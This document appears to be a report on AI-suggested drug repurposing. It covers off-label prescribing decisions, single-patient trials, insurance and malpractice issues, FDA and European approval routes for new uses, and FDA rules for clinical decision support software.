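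However, the five months is an average of very different outcomes. Of 100 such patients, about 23 would gain two years, 67 would gain nothing and 10 would die immediately. Someone who wants to spend their last six months at home could reasonably refuse.

The result for the fatal disease also depends heavily on the patient having no other treatment. If the patient had to give up a treatment that adds 12 months in half of cases, they would lose six expected months and gain five from the drug. Genetic Literacy Project's *Relying on your doctor or AI miracle cure, death and debilitation?* (2026) describes Joe Riley, a 75-year-old retired neuroscientist with chronic lymphocytic leukemia, a cancer that doctors can often control for years. He questioned several AI tools about his disease and became so confident in his understanding that he declined treatment. His son thinks Riley's psychology, including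 a distrust of doctors, was part of the reason.

In the mild disease, a stopping date can change whether the drug is worth prescribing. If harm builds up evenly over the year and the doctor stops the drug after eight weeks in everyone it has not helped, the balance becomes a gain of about 0.9 days. But skin diseases often improve on their own. If half of the patients who get no benefit from the drug feel better anyway and keep taking it, the balance is a loss of 0.6 days. The value of a stopping date therefore depends on how well the doctor can distinguish the drug's effect from natural improvement.

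### Steps for a doctor who is considering the drug

1. Look for existing treatments and open trials. A patient who seems to have run out of options may not have. Cleveland Clinic's *POEMS*, for example, lists several drug combinations for people with POEMS syndrome, a rare blood disorder, who cannot tolerate a stem cell transplant. If a trial of the proposed drug is open to the patient, it is usually the better choice, because the patient gets close monitoring and other people learn from the result.
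2. Estimate how much time the patient has. In a slow disease, waiting six months for better evidence costs little. In a patient with failing organs, a week may be too long.
3. Go through the dose, the patient's kidney and liver function and every other medicine with a pharmacist. Ask too whether the drug could rule out a later treatment. Pharmacy Times' *Respecting Patient Curiosity in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that ivermectin and fenbendazole, worm drugs that some people with cancer ask for, may cause severe shortages of blood cells and so jeopardize standard therapy.
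4. Get a second opinion from a specialist in the disease, preferably before mentioning where the drug ranked. Otherwise the ranking may influence the opinion.
5. Ask for informed consent in writing. The form should name the AI system that suggested the drug, say what kind of study supports it, and give the estimated chance of benefit along with the known side effects, the alternatives and the cost.
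6. Choose a measurable goal before the first dose, such as a fall of half in a symptom score.
7. Set a date on which the patient will stop unless the drug has met the goal, and agree on side effects that would end treatment sooner. Start with a low dose if the disease allows it.
8. Report the outcome, especially if the drug failed. CURE ID, a free website run by US health agencies, collects reports from doctors and patients on existing drugs tried in diseases that lack good treatments. Many rare diseases also have their own registries, and the FDA's MedWatch program takes reports of side effects.

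Consent forms tend to describe side effects better than they describe what is unknown. The American Academy of Pediatrics' advice on leucovorin for autism is a good example of how to describe the unknowns. It says that there is no established best dose, that nobody knows how long children should take the drug or what high doses do over many years, and that doctors have no validated way to track whether it is working. It also notes that some of leucovorin's known side effects were reported in people who were also having chemotherapy, so it is hard to tell which drug caused them. The academy considers the evidence too weak to support prescribing leucovorin for autism unless the child also has a folate deficiency in the brain. It still advises doctors to discuss the evidence with families who ask and to make the decision with them.

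Steve Brown, a technology entrepreneur, went through several of these steps as a patient. He has AL amyloidosis, a disease in which abnormal bone marrow cells make a protein that damages the organs. In The ASCO Post's *I Used AI to Supplement My Oncology Care*, he writes that his progress on standard treatment stopped after a month. AI agents he had built identified a genetic change in his cancer cells that often makes them sensitive to venetoclax, a leukemia drug. He took this as "a signal to get more expert opinions" (*Using AI to Ensure That All Patients With Cancer Have Access*, The ASCO Post) and consulted hematologists at several major cancer centers before he and his doctors chose the drug. He reports a complete response.

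Some of those centers already used venetoclax in this way, so the agents had found an existing practice, not a new idea. That made the second opinion far more useful than it would be for a drug no specialist had ever tried. (Brown now sells an AI app for people with cancer, which gives him a reason to tell the story favorably.)

### Single-patient trials

A doctor can sometimes find out whether a drug helps one particular person by running a small randomized trial on that person alone, often called an N-of-1 trial:

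1. A pharmacist prepares capsules of the drug and of a placebo that look the same.
2. The patient takes each for a set period, perhaps two weeks, and then repeats the pair. Chance decides which comes first in each pair, and neither the patient nor the doctor knows the order.
3. The patient records the symptom every day. The doctor ignores the first days of each period, while the previous treatment wears off. After five half-lives (a half-life is the time the body takes to clear half of a drug), about 3 percent of the drug is left.
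4. After three to five pairs, the pharmacist reveals the order, and the doctor compares the scores.

If the drug does nothing, it will beat the placebo in about half of the pairs, so it has a 1 in 16 chance of winning all four. Suppose a drug that works beats the placebo in 90 percent of pairs. Four wins then have a likelihood ratio of (0.9 / 0.5)⁴, or about 10.5, which would raise a 26 percent chance that the drug works to 79 percent. Three wins and a loss would raise it only to 29 percent. The trial can therefore end after sixteen weeks without an answer, in which case the patient can add more pairs or stop.

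The method suits long-lasting, fairly stable conditions such as chronic pain, itching or insomnia, and drugs that start and stop working within days. The invented patient with the skin disease would be a good candidate, but the one with six months to live would not, because nobody would take a dying patient off a drug that seemed to be working and give them a placebo. The method also can't test drugs that cure or prevent a disease, since their effect doesn't go away between periods.

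Sirolimus for Castleman disease would be a poor candidate too. The drug has a half-life of about 62 hours, so it takes around 13 days to clear, which is manageable. But the disease flares unpredictably, often after many quiet months, so each treatment or placebo period would have to last a year or more. A flare during a placebo period could destroy the patient's kidneys.

### The case for acting early

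David Fajgenbaum, Every Cure's co-founder, draws on his own illness to argue that patients should not have to wait for trials that may never happen. *Drug repurposing with AI* (Nassor, 2026) reports that Fajgenbaum nearly died of Castleman disease five times in three years, and that his doctors told him they had no treatments left. He looked for a drug by testing his own blood, without an AI system. His doctors then prescribed sirolimus off label, and he has been in remission for more than eleven years.

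Fajgenbaum, Langan and colleagues (2019) give the science behind that decision in *Identifying and targeting pathogenic PI3K/AKT/mTOR signaling*. They studied three patients whose disease had come back despite drugs against interleukin-6, the usual treatment. The first patient is unnamed, but his history matches Fajgenbaum's. Two proteins rose in his blood weeks before a flare. Both are linked to mTOR, a signaling pathway that drives cell growth and that sirolimus blocks. The pathway was unusually active in tissue from all three patients.

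The first patient's earlier remissions had lasted 7.6 months on average. On sirolimus, he had been well for 66 months when the paper appeared. But seven-drug chemotherapy had brought the disease under control before he started sirolimus, and he was also receiving antibodies that can affect the immune system. The other two patients provide better evidence for the drug. They switched to sirolimus alone during a relapse, and their symptom scores improved by 66 and 75 percent.

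The strongest part of this case is the comparison with the alternatives. In the only randomized trial of a drug against interleukin-6 for this disease, 66 percent of patients did not respond. Doctors usually gave such patients steroids or chemotherapy, also off label, with mixed results and serious side effects. So Fajgenbaum and colleagues could compare sirolimus, a cheap and well-tolerated pill, with other unproven treatments that were more toxic. Waiting was also dangerous, since about 35 percent of people with the disease die within five years of diagnosis.

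Later evidence points the same way but is still limited. *Add-on sirolimus in refractory iMCD-TAFRO*, a report on eight Japanese patients, found that four of the five with the active, severe form improved within three months, or three by a stricter definition. They took sirolimus in addition to other drugs, so it may not account for all of the improvement.

The best-known patient treated on an AI system's suggestion is Joseph Coates. Morgan's *New York Times* article, *Doctors Told Him He Was Going to Die*, describes him at 37, barely conscious after months of POEMS syndrome and too ill for the stem cell transplant that might have put it into remission. His girlfriend emailed Fajgenbaum, whom the couple had met at a conference, and Fajgenbaum's program suggested a drug combination. Coates's oncologist, Wayne Gao, thought it "a little bit crazy" and feared it would kill his patient sooner,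 according to a forum post that quotes the article. But Gao decided that "someone had to be the first", since Coates was young and had nothing else to try.

*Clinician Recognition* (2025), from Valley Medical Center, which treated Coates, says that within a week he no longer needed drugs to maintain his blood pressure. He became well enough for a transplant and was still in remission nearly two years later. By the reasoning in the two-patient example, the decision would look right even if he had died.

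How much the AI system contributed is less clear. The newspaper account credits its model with the whole drug combination, but the hospital says the program suggested chemotherapy and Gao added immunotherapy and steroids. The transplant probably explains much of the long remission. Cleveland Clinic cites a series of 59 people with POEMS syndrome in which over 90 percent responded to a transplant and 75 percent were alive after five years without the disease getting worse. The drugs' main contribution may have been getting Coates to the transplant, but they still saved his life if nothing else would have.

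In his interview with Marrs-Riggs and Roche, Fajgenbaum describes another man, about to enter hospice care, who went into a two-year remission on the drug that the algorithm had ranked highest. He also argues that a nonprofit can pursue cheap drugs for rare diseases when no company has a commercial reason to test them. If he is right, many patients are told to wait for trials that nobody is planning.

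### Unseen failures, lost trials and shortages

Newspapers report recoveries like these but few of the failures. Suppose doctors give AI-ranked drugs to 300 dying patients and none of the drugs works. If 3 percent recover for other reasons, such as a change in their chemotherapy, nine will have a remarkable story to tell. The families of the other 291 may never hear that a program suggested the drug.

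Early use can also make it harder to find out whether a treatment works. In the 1990s, American doctors gave tens of thousands of women with breast cancer very high doses of approved chemotherapy drugs, followed by a transplant of their own blood-forming cells. Women could get this treatment outside the randomized trials, without the chance of being assigned to the standard dose, so the trials took years to fill. Most of the results came out around 1999 and 2000, and they showed no clear gain in survival from a treatment that was harsh and sometimes fatal.

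The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, describes a recent case in which a specialist recommended metformin for a child whose brain tumor, an ependymoma, had come back. The specialist was planning a trial of the drug for this tumor, and the child's own oncologist asked for ethical advice. The ethicists advised against prescribing metformin because the data did not support its use and it carried real risks. They added that unproven treatment outside a trial can give families false hope, undermine research and pressure other doctors to offer it too.

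The lack of data is the best of these reasons. A fatal disease justifies trying a drug with a lower chance of success, but a drug with only a theoretical benefit may have even less than a 3 percent chance of working. The argument about research is strong only when the patient could join a trial now or soon, because otherwise refusing the drug does nothing for recruitment.

It is also hard to show that off-label use has drawn patients away from any particular trial of a repurposed drug for a rare disease. The Japanese sirolimus trial stopped with two of its planned 20 patients, but Koga and colleagues attribute this to COVID-19 and trouble getting placebo pills. The patient on placebo got worse and then improved after switching to sirolimus, though everyone knew about the switch. CDCN (2019), a Castleman disease research network that Fajgenbaum co-founded, announced an American trial for up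 to 24 patients, but the registry data that Syfrah republishes list an enrollment of seven, without a reason. Easy access to sirolimus may have reduced enrollment, but so may the rarity of the disease. Brown learned that a trial of his own drug combination had closed because it could not find enough eligible patients.

Off-label prescribing can contribute to drug shortages. People with lupus had trouble getting hydroxychloroquine in 2020, and semaglutide was on the FDA's shortage list from 2022 until early 2025, partly because people without diabetes were taking Ozempic to lose weight. Treating one patient with a rare disease will not cause a shortage, but a proposal for a common disease can, especially if it reaches television. Fajgenbaum says a news story tripled leucovorin prescriptions. A doctor who prescribes a scarce drug on weak evidence may be taking it from someone it is known to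 help.

### Insurance and malpractice

American insurers may refuse to pay for an off-label use. Medicare's drug plans can cover one only if certain official drug references support it, though the rules for cancer are somewhat broader. A new AI proposal for a rare disease will hardly ever appear in those references. Private insurers often apply similar standards, but the doctor can usually appeal and submit published evidence.

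In practice, price often matters more than evidence. *Off-label policy through the lens of trazodone usage and spending* (Kadiyala, Chenoweth and Watanabe, 2025) estimates that Americans filled 24 million prescriptions for the antidepressant trazodone in 2019, at least 85 percent of them off label, mainly for insomnia and anxiety. The value of these uses is uncertain, but insurers had little reason to question a prescription that cost only about $12. A newer cancer drug can cost more than $10,000 a month, and a patient whose insurer refuses to cover it may have to ask the manufacturer for free supplies or go without.

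Insurers do not always favor the better-supported requests either. Blankart and Lichtenberg cite a Swiss study of requests for cancer drugs, 57 percent of which were off label, which found that supporting evidence from clinical trials did not make payment more likely. Courts can also press insurers to cover treatments that lack good evidence. In 1993 a California jury awarded $89 million against an insurer that had refused to pay for a breast cancer patient's high-dose chemotherapy and transplant, years before trials showed that the treatment was no better than standard treatment.

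Prescribing off label is not in itself malpractice. *Off-Label Drug Use*, from Coverys, a company that insures doctors, says that off-label treatment is sometimes the standard of care and that withholding it may be a disservice to the patient. American courts generally ask whether the doctor acted as a reasonably careful doctor would have in the same situation. A high rank from an AI system is unlikely to satisfy a court by itself. The doctor's position is much stronger if the medical record contains the papers behind the proposal, the specialist's opinion, the signed consent form and the date for stopping. Some malpractice policies exclude experimental treatment, so the doctor should check with the insurer before prescribing.

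China's 2021 Physician Law allows off-label prescribing when no better treatment exists, medical evidence supports the use and the patient consents. *Off-label drug use in China after the Physician Law (2021)* reports figures from one hospital's obstetrics department before and after the law took effect. The share of off-label use without sufficient evidence fell from 30 to 9 percent among inpatients and from 8 to 2.5 percent among outpatients. The study covered only one department and had no comparison group, so the law may not be the only cause of the drop.

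## Getting a new use tested and approved

Doctors can prescribe a drug off label for decades without anyone adding the new use to its label. Official approval still helps patients, because it makes insurers more likely to pay and requires the FDA to check the evidence and the dose. To get approval, usually somebody must run a trial and a company must file an application, but companies have little reason to do either for an old, cheap drug.

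### When a study needs the FDA's permission

Before researchers test an unapproved drug in people in the United States, they must send the FDA an investigational new drug application (IND). It describes the drug, its known risks and the plan for the study, which can start after 30 days unless the FDA objects. A study of an approved drug does not need an IND if it meets all of these conditions:

- The investigators don't plan to use the results to add a new use to the label or to make a significant change to the drug's advertising.
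- The dose, the way of giving the drug and the choice of patients don't significantly increase the risk.
- An ethics committee reviews the study, and the participants give informed consent.
- Nobody promotes the drug for the use under study.

A small university trial of metformin at its ordinary dose could therefore go ahead without an IND if the researchers only want to publish the result, but not if they want to use it to change the label. Donald Lo, scientific lead of the European repurposing consortium REMEDi4ALL, advises researchers to plan for the label from the start. He told a public meeting in August 2026 that most people with repurposing ideas have never developed a drug, and that money is too scarce for studies that don't lead toward approval. The transcript is in the Reagan-Udall Foundation's *Drug Repurposing* (2026). (Congress created the foundation to support the FDA.)

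A doctor can prescribe an approved drug off label to one patient without an investigational new drug application (IND), but needs one to use a drug approved only in other countries, such as nitroxoline, a European antibiotic for urinary infections. Researchers in San Francisco tested 2,177 drugs on *Balamuthia*, an amoeba that causes brain inflammation fatal in over 95 percent of cases, and found that nitroxoline killed it. A doctor later got emergency permission to give nitroxoline to a dying patient, who recovered. A young girl later treated with the drug also recovered.

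At the same meeting, Heather Stone of the FDA said the CDC had waited for the second case before recommending the drug, according to the Reagan-Udall Foundation. She estimated survival at about 50 percent, compared with 5 percent before. The estimate is rough because doctors have reported fewer than 200 cases of the infection.

### How a new use gets onto the label

The law requires substantial evidence of effectiveness for any new use, whether the drug is old or new. This means evidence from "adequate and well-controlled investigations". One such study can be enough if other evidence confirms it, according to the FDA's *Drug Repurposing for Unmet Medical Needs; Request for Information* (2026).

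| Route | Who has to act | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Supplemental application | The company that holds the drug's approval | The company may see no profit in it |
| 505(b)(2) application | Any company with its own version of the drug | Cheap generic copies compete with that version |
| Public notice | The FDA reviews the papers and publishes its finding | A company still has to apply |
| Project Renewal | The FDA's cancer office prepares the case | Cancer drugs only, and companies can refuse |
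| MODERN Labeling Act | The FDA orders generic makers to update their labels | Works only if the original maker has given up its approval |

A 505(b)(2) application, named for a section of the drug law, can rely partly on studies the applicant did not run. A company could cite the FDA's earlier findings on the drug's safety, add published papers, and pay only for a trial of the new use. The application fee alone is over $4 million, although applicants with drugs for rare diseases are usually exempt.

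The evidence doesn't always have to come from a new trial. In 2021, the FDA used data from the national transplant registry to approve tacrolimus for lung transplants. But Marie Bradley, who advises the FDA on such evidence, said at the August meeting that companies had a strong commercial interest in every such approval so far.

The FDA's Project Renewal began in 2018 (Pink Sheet, *Oncology Drug Safety Is Key Focus In US FDA’s Generic Label Updates*) and targeted 40 older chemotherapy drugs (Citeline, *Project Renewal*). By May 2026 it had updated three labels. Cancer should be the easiest field for this work, since public research groups have run many trials of old cancer drugs and survival is easy to measure. FDA staff use treatment guidelines to find promising uses, but they also read the underlying trials because the guidelines sometimes cite thin or outdated evidence.

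The MODERN Labeling Act of 2020 lets the FDA require generic makers to add a well-supported use to their labels if the original drug has no remaining patents or other exclusive rights and its maker gave up the approval for reasons other than safety or effectiveness. The FDA first used this power in June 2026, for the acne drug isotretinoin. That update dealt with the label's format and safety warnings, so it did not test the use of the law to add a new disease.

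### Why nobody pays

Over 80 percent of approved drugs are generic, according to David Fajgenbaum. Suppose a trial costs $20 million and shows that a generic pill helps 50,000 people, who each take one a day. If manufacturers earn 2 cents on each pill, the new use brings in $365,000 a year. If ten companies share the market equally, the one that paid for the trial earns $36,500 a year and needs about 550 years to recover the cost.

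The law rewards an approved new use with a temporary monopoly, usually three years if the use required new trials and seven if it is for a rare disease. But generic makers can leave the protected use off their labels, and pharmacists usually supply the cheapest version whatever disease the patient has. Snow and Richardson (2026) add in *Old Drugs, New Tricks* that generic makers would have to share any benefit among themselves.

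A monopoly is worth more when no approved rival exists, but patients or their insurers then pay higher prices. Several companies used to sell colchicine, an old gout drug, without FDA approval. After URL Pharma ran trials and won approval for its version in 2009, the FDA ordered the others off the market, and the price rose from 9 cents a pill to $4.85.

Generic drug makers may not want a new use even if somebody else pays for the trial. Janet Woodcock, a former acting head of the FDA, said at the August meeting that a longer label gives them extra work, such as monitoring side effects in the new patients. But in Lo's experience, most companies will accept a small loss if public money has paid for the evidence and the plan is professional.

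### Leucovorin and approval from published papers

In March 2026 the FDA approved a new use of leucovorin, a form of folate, without a clinical trial. The approval is a good test of how far a proposal can get on published papers. People found and combined the papers, but an AI discovery program would have had the same ones to work with.

The approved use is treating cerebral folate deficiency, in which too little folate reaches the brain. In one very rare form, faults in the gene *FOLR1* disable the protein that carries folate into the fluid around the brain. Children with this form develop seizures, movement problems and severe developmental delays, and get steadily worse. Leucovorin can still get into the brain, and doctors have used it for this disease for about 20 years.

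The FDA's interest in leucovorin began with autism. López Lloreda (2025), in *The 23 studies the FDA based its expanded leucovorin label on*, reports that an official at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) consulted experts and autistic people and listed about a dozen drugs that some doctors already prescribed for autism traits, with leucovorin near the top. FDA staff then searched the literature and found 23 publications on 46 patients, mostly toddlers, with the *FOLR1* form of the deficiency. About 85 percent of the patients had improved.

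The case for autism itself was much weaker. It depended on the idea that some autistic children have antibodies that block the folate receptor. Joseph Buxbaum, who directs an autism research center at Mount Sinai in New York, told López Lloreda that the work behind this idea was poorly controlled and inconsistent.

The government's announcement nevertheless centered on autism. At the White House on September 22, 2025, the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, said the label change would let "hundreds of thousands of kids" with autism benefit. A health department press release said it would authorize treatment for autistic children. George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug center, told López Lloreda that the agency was not proposing to approve the drug for autism. The administration had no new evidence for that use, according to *An unproven autism drug got a boost after a White House briefing*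 (Cunningham, 2026).

Leucovorin prescriptions rose sharply after a White House announcement on autism. CIDRAP's *Prescriptions for leucovorin soar after White House announcement on autism* describes a study by Kao-Ping Chua and colleagues in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which used a database covering 93 percent of American retail prescriptions.

| Time | Weekly leucovorin prescribing per 100,000 children |
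|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | 1.0 |
| Just before the announcement | 4.6 |
| Just after the announcement | 6.7 |
| Mid-December 2025 | 8.0 |

Over the year, the number of children with a prescription in a given week rose about 700 percent, from 734 to 5,858. The announcement can't explain the whole increase, because about half of it came before the announcement, perhaps partly due to earlier news stories. But the 46 percent jump around the announcement is hard to attribute to chance, and prescribing to adults did not change. In all, 47,394 children received the drug during the study.

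The evidence for autism then became weaker still. In early 2026, the *European Journal of Pediatrics* retracted a 2024 trial that had been one of the largest to suggest a benefit. (pharmaphorum's *FDA approves leucovorin* dates the retraction to the end of January, and CIDRAP to February.)

On March 10 the FDA approved leucovorin only for people with cerebral folate deficiency and a confirmed *FOLR1* variant, who number fewer than one in a million. Fierce Pharma's *FDA approves leucovorin for ultrarare cerebral folate deficiency subset without clinical trial* (2026) gives the main figures from the label. Of the 46 patients, 27 took leucovorin only by mouth, and 24 of those improved (89 percent). The other three neither improved nor got worse.

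With so few patients, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 71 to 98 percent. Selective publication is a greater concern. If only half of all patients improved, doctors would have to publish successes eight times as often as failures to produce a count of 24 to 3. That much bias seems unlikely, because only a few dozen cases are known worldwide and almost any of them would be worth publishing.

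At the August meeting, Emily Freilich, who directs the FDA's neurology division, described the work involved besides finding the papers. GSK, the original maker, had stopped selling its brand in the 1990s, so the FDA had to reactivate the old approval before it could change the label. Her staff also had to settle on a dose and check that the approved tablets would act like the products in the case reports, which often omitted what the patients had taken.

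GSK filed the application at the FDA's request but will not make the drug again. Patients will get generic versions. Generic manufacturers must copy the original label, with limited exceptions, according to an FDA training presentation.

FDA officials defend the approval mainly by citing the drug's mechanism and the size of its effect. Leucovorin supplies the folate these patients' brains lack, and most of them improved although the disease normally gets steadily worse. A placebo trial would be nearly impossible to fill and, in the officials' view, unethical. The officials also considered a broader label for autism and decided the data did not support it. In the FDA's announcement, Tracy Beth Høeg, then acting head of the drug center, said the agency had kept its usual standard of evidence.

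Critics object more to the publicity than to the narrow label. Shafali Jeste, a pediatrician at the University of California, Los Angeles, expected families to ask for the drug whatever the label said, and warned of side effects and shortages. Fierce Pharma also questions whether the FDA is being consistent. Another FDA center had refused to let uniQure support its gene therapy for Huntington's disease by comparing treated patients with the usual course of the disease, although the FDA made a similar comparison for leucovorin. The difference may be justified, since Huntington's is common enough for a controlled trial and usually progresses slowly, which makes a benefit harder to see without one.

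The narrow approval seems sound, but few AI proposals could be approved the same way. The approval depended on a disease that reliably gets worse, a drug that replaces something missing, and a large effect in most patients. Case reports would be weak evidence for a drug that modestly improves depression, because depression often improves without treatment.

### The FDA's 2026 call for candidates

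In May 2026 the FDA cited leucovorin as a precedent when it asked the public to suggest more drugs. Its notice covers approved drugs that no company seems interested in relabeling, and sorts them by how much evidence exists:

| Evidence | What the FDA could do |
|---|---|
| Enough to show that the drug is safe and effective for the new use | Consider a label change without a new trial |
| Early signals in patients, such as case reports or a small pilot study | Consider the drug for further study |
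| Signals only from cells, drug screens or AI | Consider the drug for further study, starting with the first evidence in patients |

The FDA's press release also lists AI findings as preclinical data, so a new AI proposal starts in the lowest group however high its score. AI could also help find candidates for the top group by collecting trials that nobody has yet put together. The notice includes no funding for the studies that the other two groups need.

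The FDA received 608 comments by the July deadline, or 547 after it removed near-duplicates. Slides from the Reagan-Udall Foundation (2026) give a preliminary count:

- 420 comments recommended at least one drug, and together they named 132 different drug-disease pairs.
- 223 comments, about 40 percent, mentioned ketamine, mostly for depression. Ember Health, a company that offers ketamine treatment, had urged patients and doctors to write in.
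- 139 comments were about long COVID. They suggested 23 treatments, none of which had more than eight recommendations.
- 93 comments mentioned rare diseases, 82 of them in all.

Mental health was the most popular field, although the FDA had left it off its list of priorities. Caroline Huang, who presented the figures, said that the number of comments would not determine whether a drug had enough evidence.

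*Drug repurposing* (Al-Faruque, 2026) describes what the larger organizations wanted. The US Chamber of Commerce asked for stronger monopoly rights to reward companies that pay for trials. The generic makers' association asked the FDA not to disturb the rules that let cheap copies onto the market. The National Organization for Rare Diseases wanted clearer rules for evidence from patient records, partly because off-label use can make it hard to recruit patients for trials. Duke-Margolis, a health policy center, suggested a new approval route for nonprofits and universities, which do much of the work on generic drugs but must use a system designed for companies.

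In August the FDA said it would publish a full analysis of the comments and a framework for choosing candidates. It has also signed a research agreement with Every Cure to use the MATRIX platform to look for generic drugs that might treat rare diseases. The agreement could give the FDA useful experience with these systems, though the agency may later have to judge candidates its own partner proposed.

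Woodcock, who sits on Every Cure's board, doubts that a new label alone will change much, because doctors rarely read the labels of generic drugs. She also asked who would produce the evidence, who would submit it and who at the FDA would review it, since staff who review new drugs have deadlines. She suggested that the FDA simply publish a finding that a use is safe and effective, which patients could show to their insurers.

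Every Cure sometimes works through treatment guidelines instead. Its platform gave the cancer drug lenalidomide a high score for Rosai-Dorfman disease, a rare disorder of immune cells. Fajgenbaum told the August meeting that Every Cure worked with a doctor to present the case, and that the main American cancer guidelines now list lenalidomide with a steroid as a preferred first treatment. Guidelines can change faster than a drug's label, but the FDA doesn't check the evidence for the change.

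Political support for the FDA's effort may not last. Makary left the agency in May, the same month the call for candidates came out. McGovern (2026) reports in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* that another of his programs, which promised faster reviews, has awarded no vouchers since then, but the health department says the program continues.

### Europe and Britain

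Lo told the August meeting that European insurers and health services are much less likely than American ones to pay for an off-label use, so a new label matters more to patients there. In 2021 the European Medicines Agency (EMA) and national regulators opened a pilot for universities and nonprofits with evidence for a new use of an off-patent drug. Regulators advised them on what further evidence they would need. The main obstacle remained because a company still had to apply for the label change.

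The European Commission proposed a remedy in 2023 as part of a wider reform of drug law. A nonprofit could send its evidence to regulators, and if they judged it favorably, the companies that sell the drug would have to add the new use to their labels. The proposal also offered four years of data protection to companies that run new studies of some old drugs. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on the reform in December 2025, after changing parts of the Commission's text. The new rules apply only after formal adoption and a transition period, so a nonprofit with a proposal ready cannot use them yet.

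The Medicines Repurposing Programme, which Britain's National Health Service began in 2021, helped get anastrozole, an off-patent breast cancer drug, licensed to prevent the disease in women at increased risk. The evidence was far stronger than for most repurposing proposals. In a trial of 3,864 women randomly assigned to anastrozole or a placebo for five years, 85 in the anastrozole group had developed breast cancer after about eleven years, compared with 165 on placebo.

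British guidelines had recommended this use since 2017, but few women took the drug. In 2023 the generic maker Accord applied for the license without seeking a profit, and the regulator granted it. The NHS could help because the research was finished and a company was willing to file. An AI proposal supported only by cell studies would first need someone to pay for trials.

### Paying for trials and making them cheaper

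Governments and charities provide most of the money for testing repurposed drugs. ARPA-H supports Every Cure. The NIH sponsors trials of off-patent drugs in children under a program that Congress renewed in February 2026, according to Mondaq's *FDA renews focus on drug repurposing with new RFI* (2026). The charity Cures Within Reach has started a project with the research organization Biohub to check how reliable AI repurposing platforms are.

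The EU-funded REMEDi4ALL helps researchers turn an idea into a plan that regulators will accept, then looks for a company to file the application. It has dealt with more than 300 projects, about half of them already in clinical testing. In August 2026 it hoped for its first label extension later that year, and its EU grant was close to ending. A paper that REMEDi4ALL (2026) announced in December lists 59 policies that could help, including changes to funding, pricing and reimbursement.

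Even a promising candidate can take many years. NIH researchers began following patients with Niemann-Pick type C, a fatal inherited brain disease, in 2006. A cyclodextrin, a compound that drug makers already used to dissolve other medicines, later looked promising, and a company applied for its approval in 2025.

Platform trials can save time and money. A platform trial tests several drugs against one shared comparison group, and investigators can drop a drug that isn't working or add another without setting up a new trial. Testing four drugs in separate trials, each with 300 patients on the drug and 300 on placebo, takes 2,400 patients, while a platform trial with one placebo group of 300 takes 1,500. Investigators should compare a drug that joins late only with patients who enrolled during the same period, because the disease or its standard treatment may have changed.

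RECOVERY, the British COVID-19 trial that tested hydroxychloroquine and baricitinib, was a platform of this kind. It kept costs down by using short forms and routine NHS records. It also tested dexamethasone, a cheap steroid. Among patients on ventilators, 29 percent of those given dexamethasone died, compared with 41 percent of those who didn't get it. Within about two years, the trial had shown that baricitinib and dexamethasone reduced deaths and that hydroxychloroquine, a popular proposal, did not.

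MND-SMART, a British platform trial in motor neuron disease, which includes ALS, is a closer example of testing proposals from the literature. Its investigators chose the first two drugs, memantine and trazodone, after systematically reviewing published research, and stopped testing both in 2023 because neither seemed likely to help. Separate trials would probably have taken longer to reach the same answer, and the platform could then test another drug.

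Platform trials work best for diseases with many patients. For a rare disease, investigators can give everyone the drug, then randomly switch some of those who improve to a placebo. If the patients on the placebo get worse and those still on the drug don't, the drug probably caused the improvement. This design has the same limits as a single-patient trial.

Patients with the same rare disease may also respond differently to the same drug. Matthew Hall of the NIH described a laboratory search for treatments for Sanfilippo syndrome, an inherited disease that destroys the brain. One approved drug worked on a patient's cells, and the patient seems to have benefited from it. The drug had no effect on cells from other patients with the syndrome, so a trial that reported only the average result could have missed that benefit.

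## Rules for the software that makes the proposal

The FDA must approve a new use before it goes on a drug's label, but many AI systems that propose new uses do not need the agency's permission. American law regulates only some medical software as a medical device. Whether a program counts as a device depends mainly on who will use it, what its maker intends it for, and whether the user can check its reasoning.

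Software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Unless the risk is low, the maker usually has to show the FDA, before selling the software, that it is safe and effective or that it is equivalent to a device already on the market. In December 2016 Congress exempted some clinical decision support, which is software that gives health professionals information or recommendations about a patient's care. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. The FDA issued this guidance on January 6 and reissued it with a minor correction on January 29. It replaced a 2022 version that critics thought went beyond the statute, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

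### The four criteria for exempt software

To be exempt, software must meet all four criteria:

1. It does not analyze medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns from equipment such as heart monitors.
2. It displays or analyzes medical information, such as a patient's diagnosis, a guideline or a peer-reviewed study.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
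4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that he or she does not rely primarily on the software.

The first criterion excludes repurposing tools that read genetic sequences, because the FDA counts a sequence as a pattern. For example, software that reads a file of a patient's genetic variants and recommends approved treatments is a device (full text in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance*, 2026). If a doctor instead types in the result of an FDA-authorized test for one mutation, the software can be exempt.

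For the second criterion, the FDA looks for "well-understood and accepted sources", such as peer-reviewed papers, clinical guidelines and textbooks. The information should also be accurate and leave out nothing important. In literature-based discovery, every paper behind a proposal may be peer-reviewed, but the conclusion the system draws by combining them is new, so nobody has accepted it yet. The FDA does not explain how it would treat such a conclusion. A knowledge graph built by an error-prone program like SemRep would have trouble meeting this criterion unless somebody had checked the relevant edges.

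The third criterion allows a list of options, even a ranked one, but not a specific instruction. In 2022 the FDA treated software that gave a single recommendation as a device. It now says it will not enforce the device rules if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other criteria. One of its examples is a program that recommends a particular approved antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics.

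Covington points out that the FDA has not defined "clinically appropriate". FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) calls the change a bit confusing, since software that outputs a specific treatment still fails the third criterion as written. Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* warns developers not to assume that the FDA now tolerates all software that gives only one recommendation. If a program names one treatment when others would also be appropriate, it is still a device. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) adds that the FDA can stop tolerating a product or a whole category.

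The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by describing the intended patients, the information the software needs, how it works, the data behind it and the results of any validation. The software should also point out missing information about the patient. In one of the FDA's examples, a program ranks approved cancer drugs by their results in a database of clinical studies. It can be exempt because it gives doctors the full study reports, summarizes the strength of each and identifies the studies that best match the patient. In another example, a program ranks depression treatments in much the same way but is a device, because doctors can't get the full reports or see which studies match.

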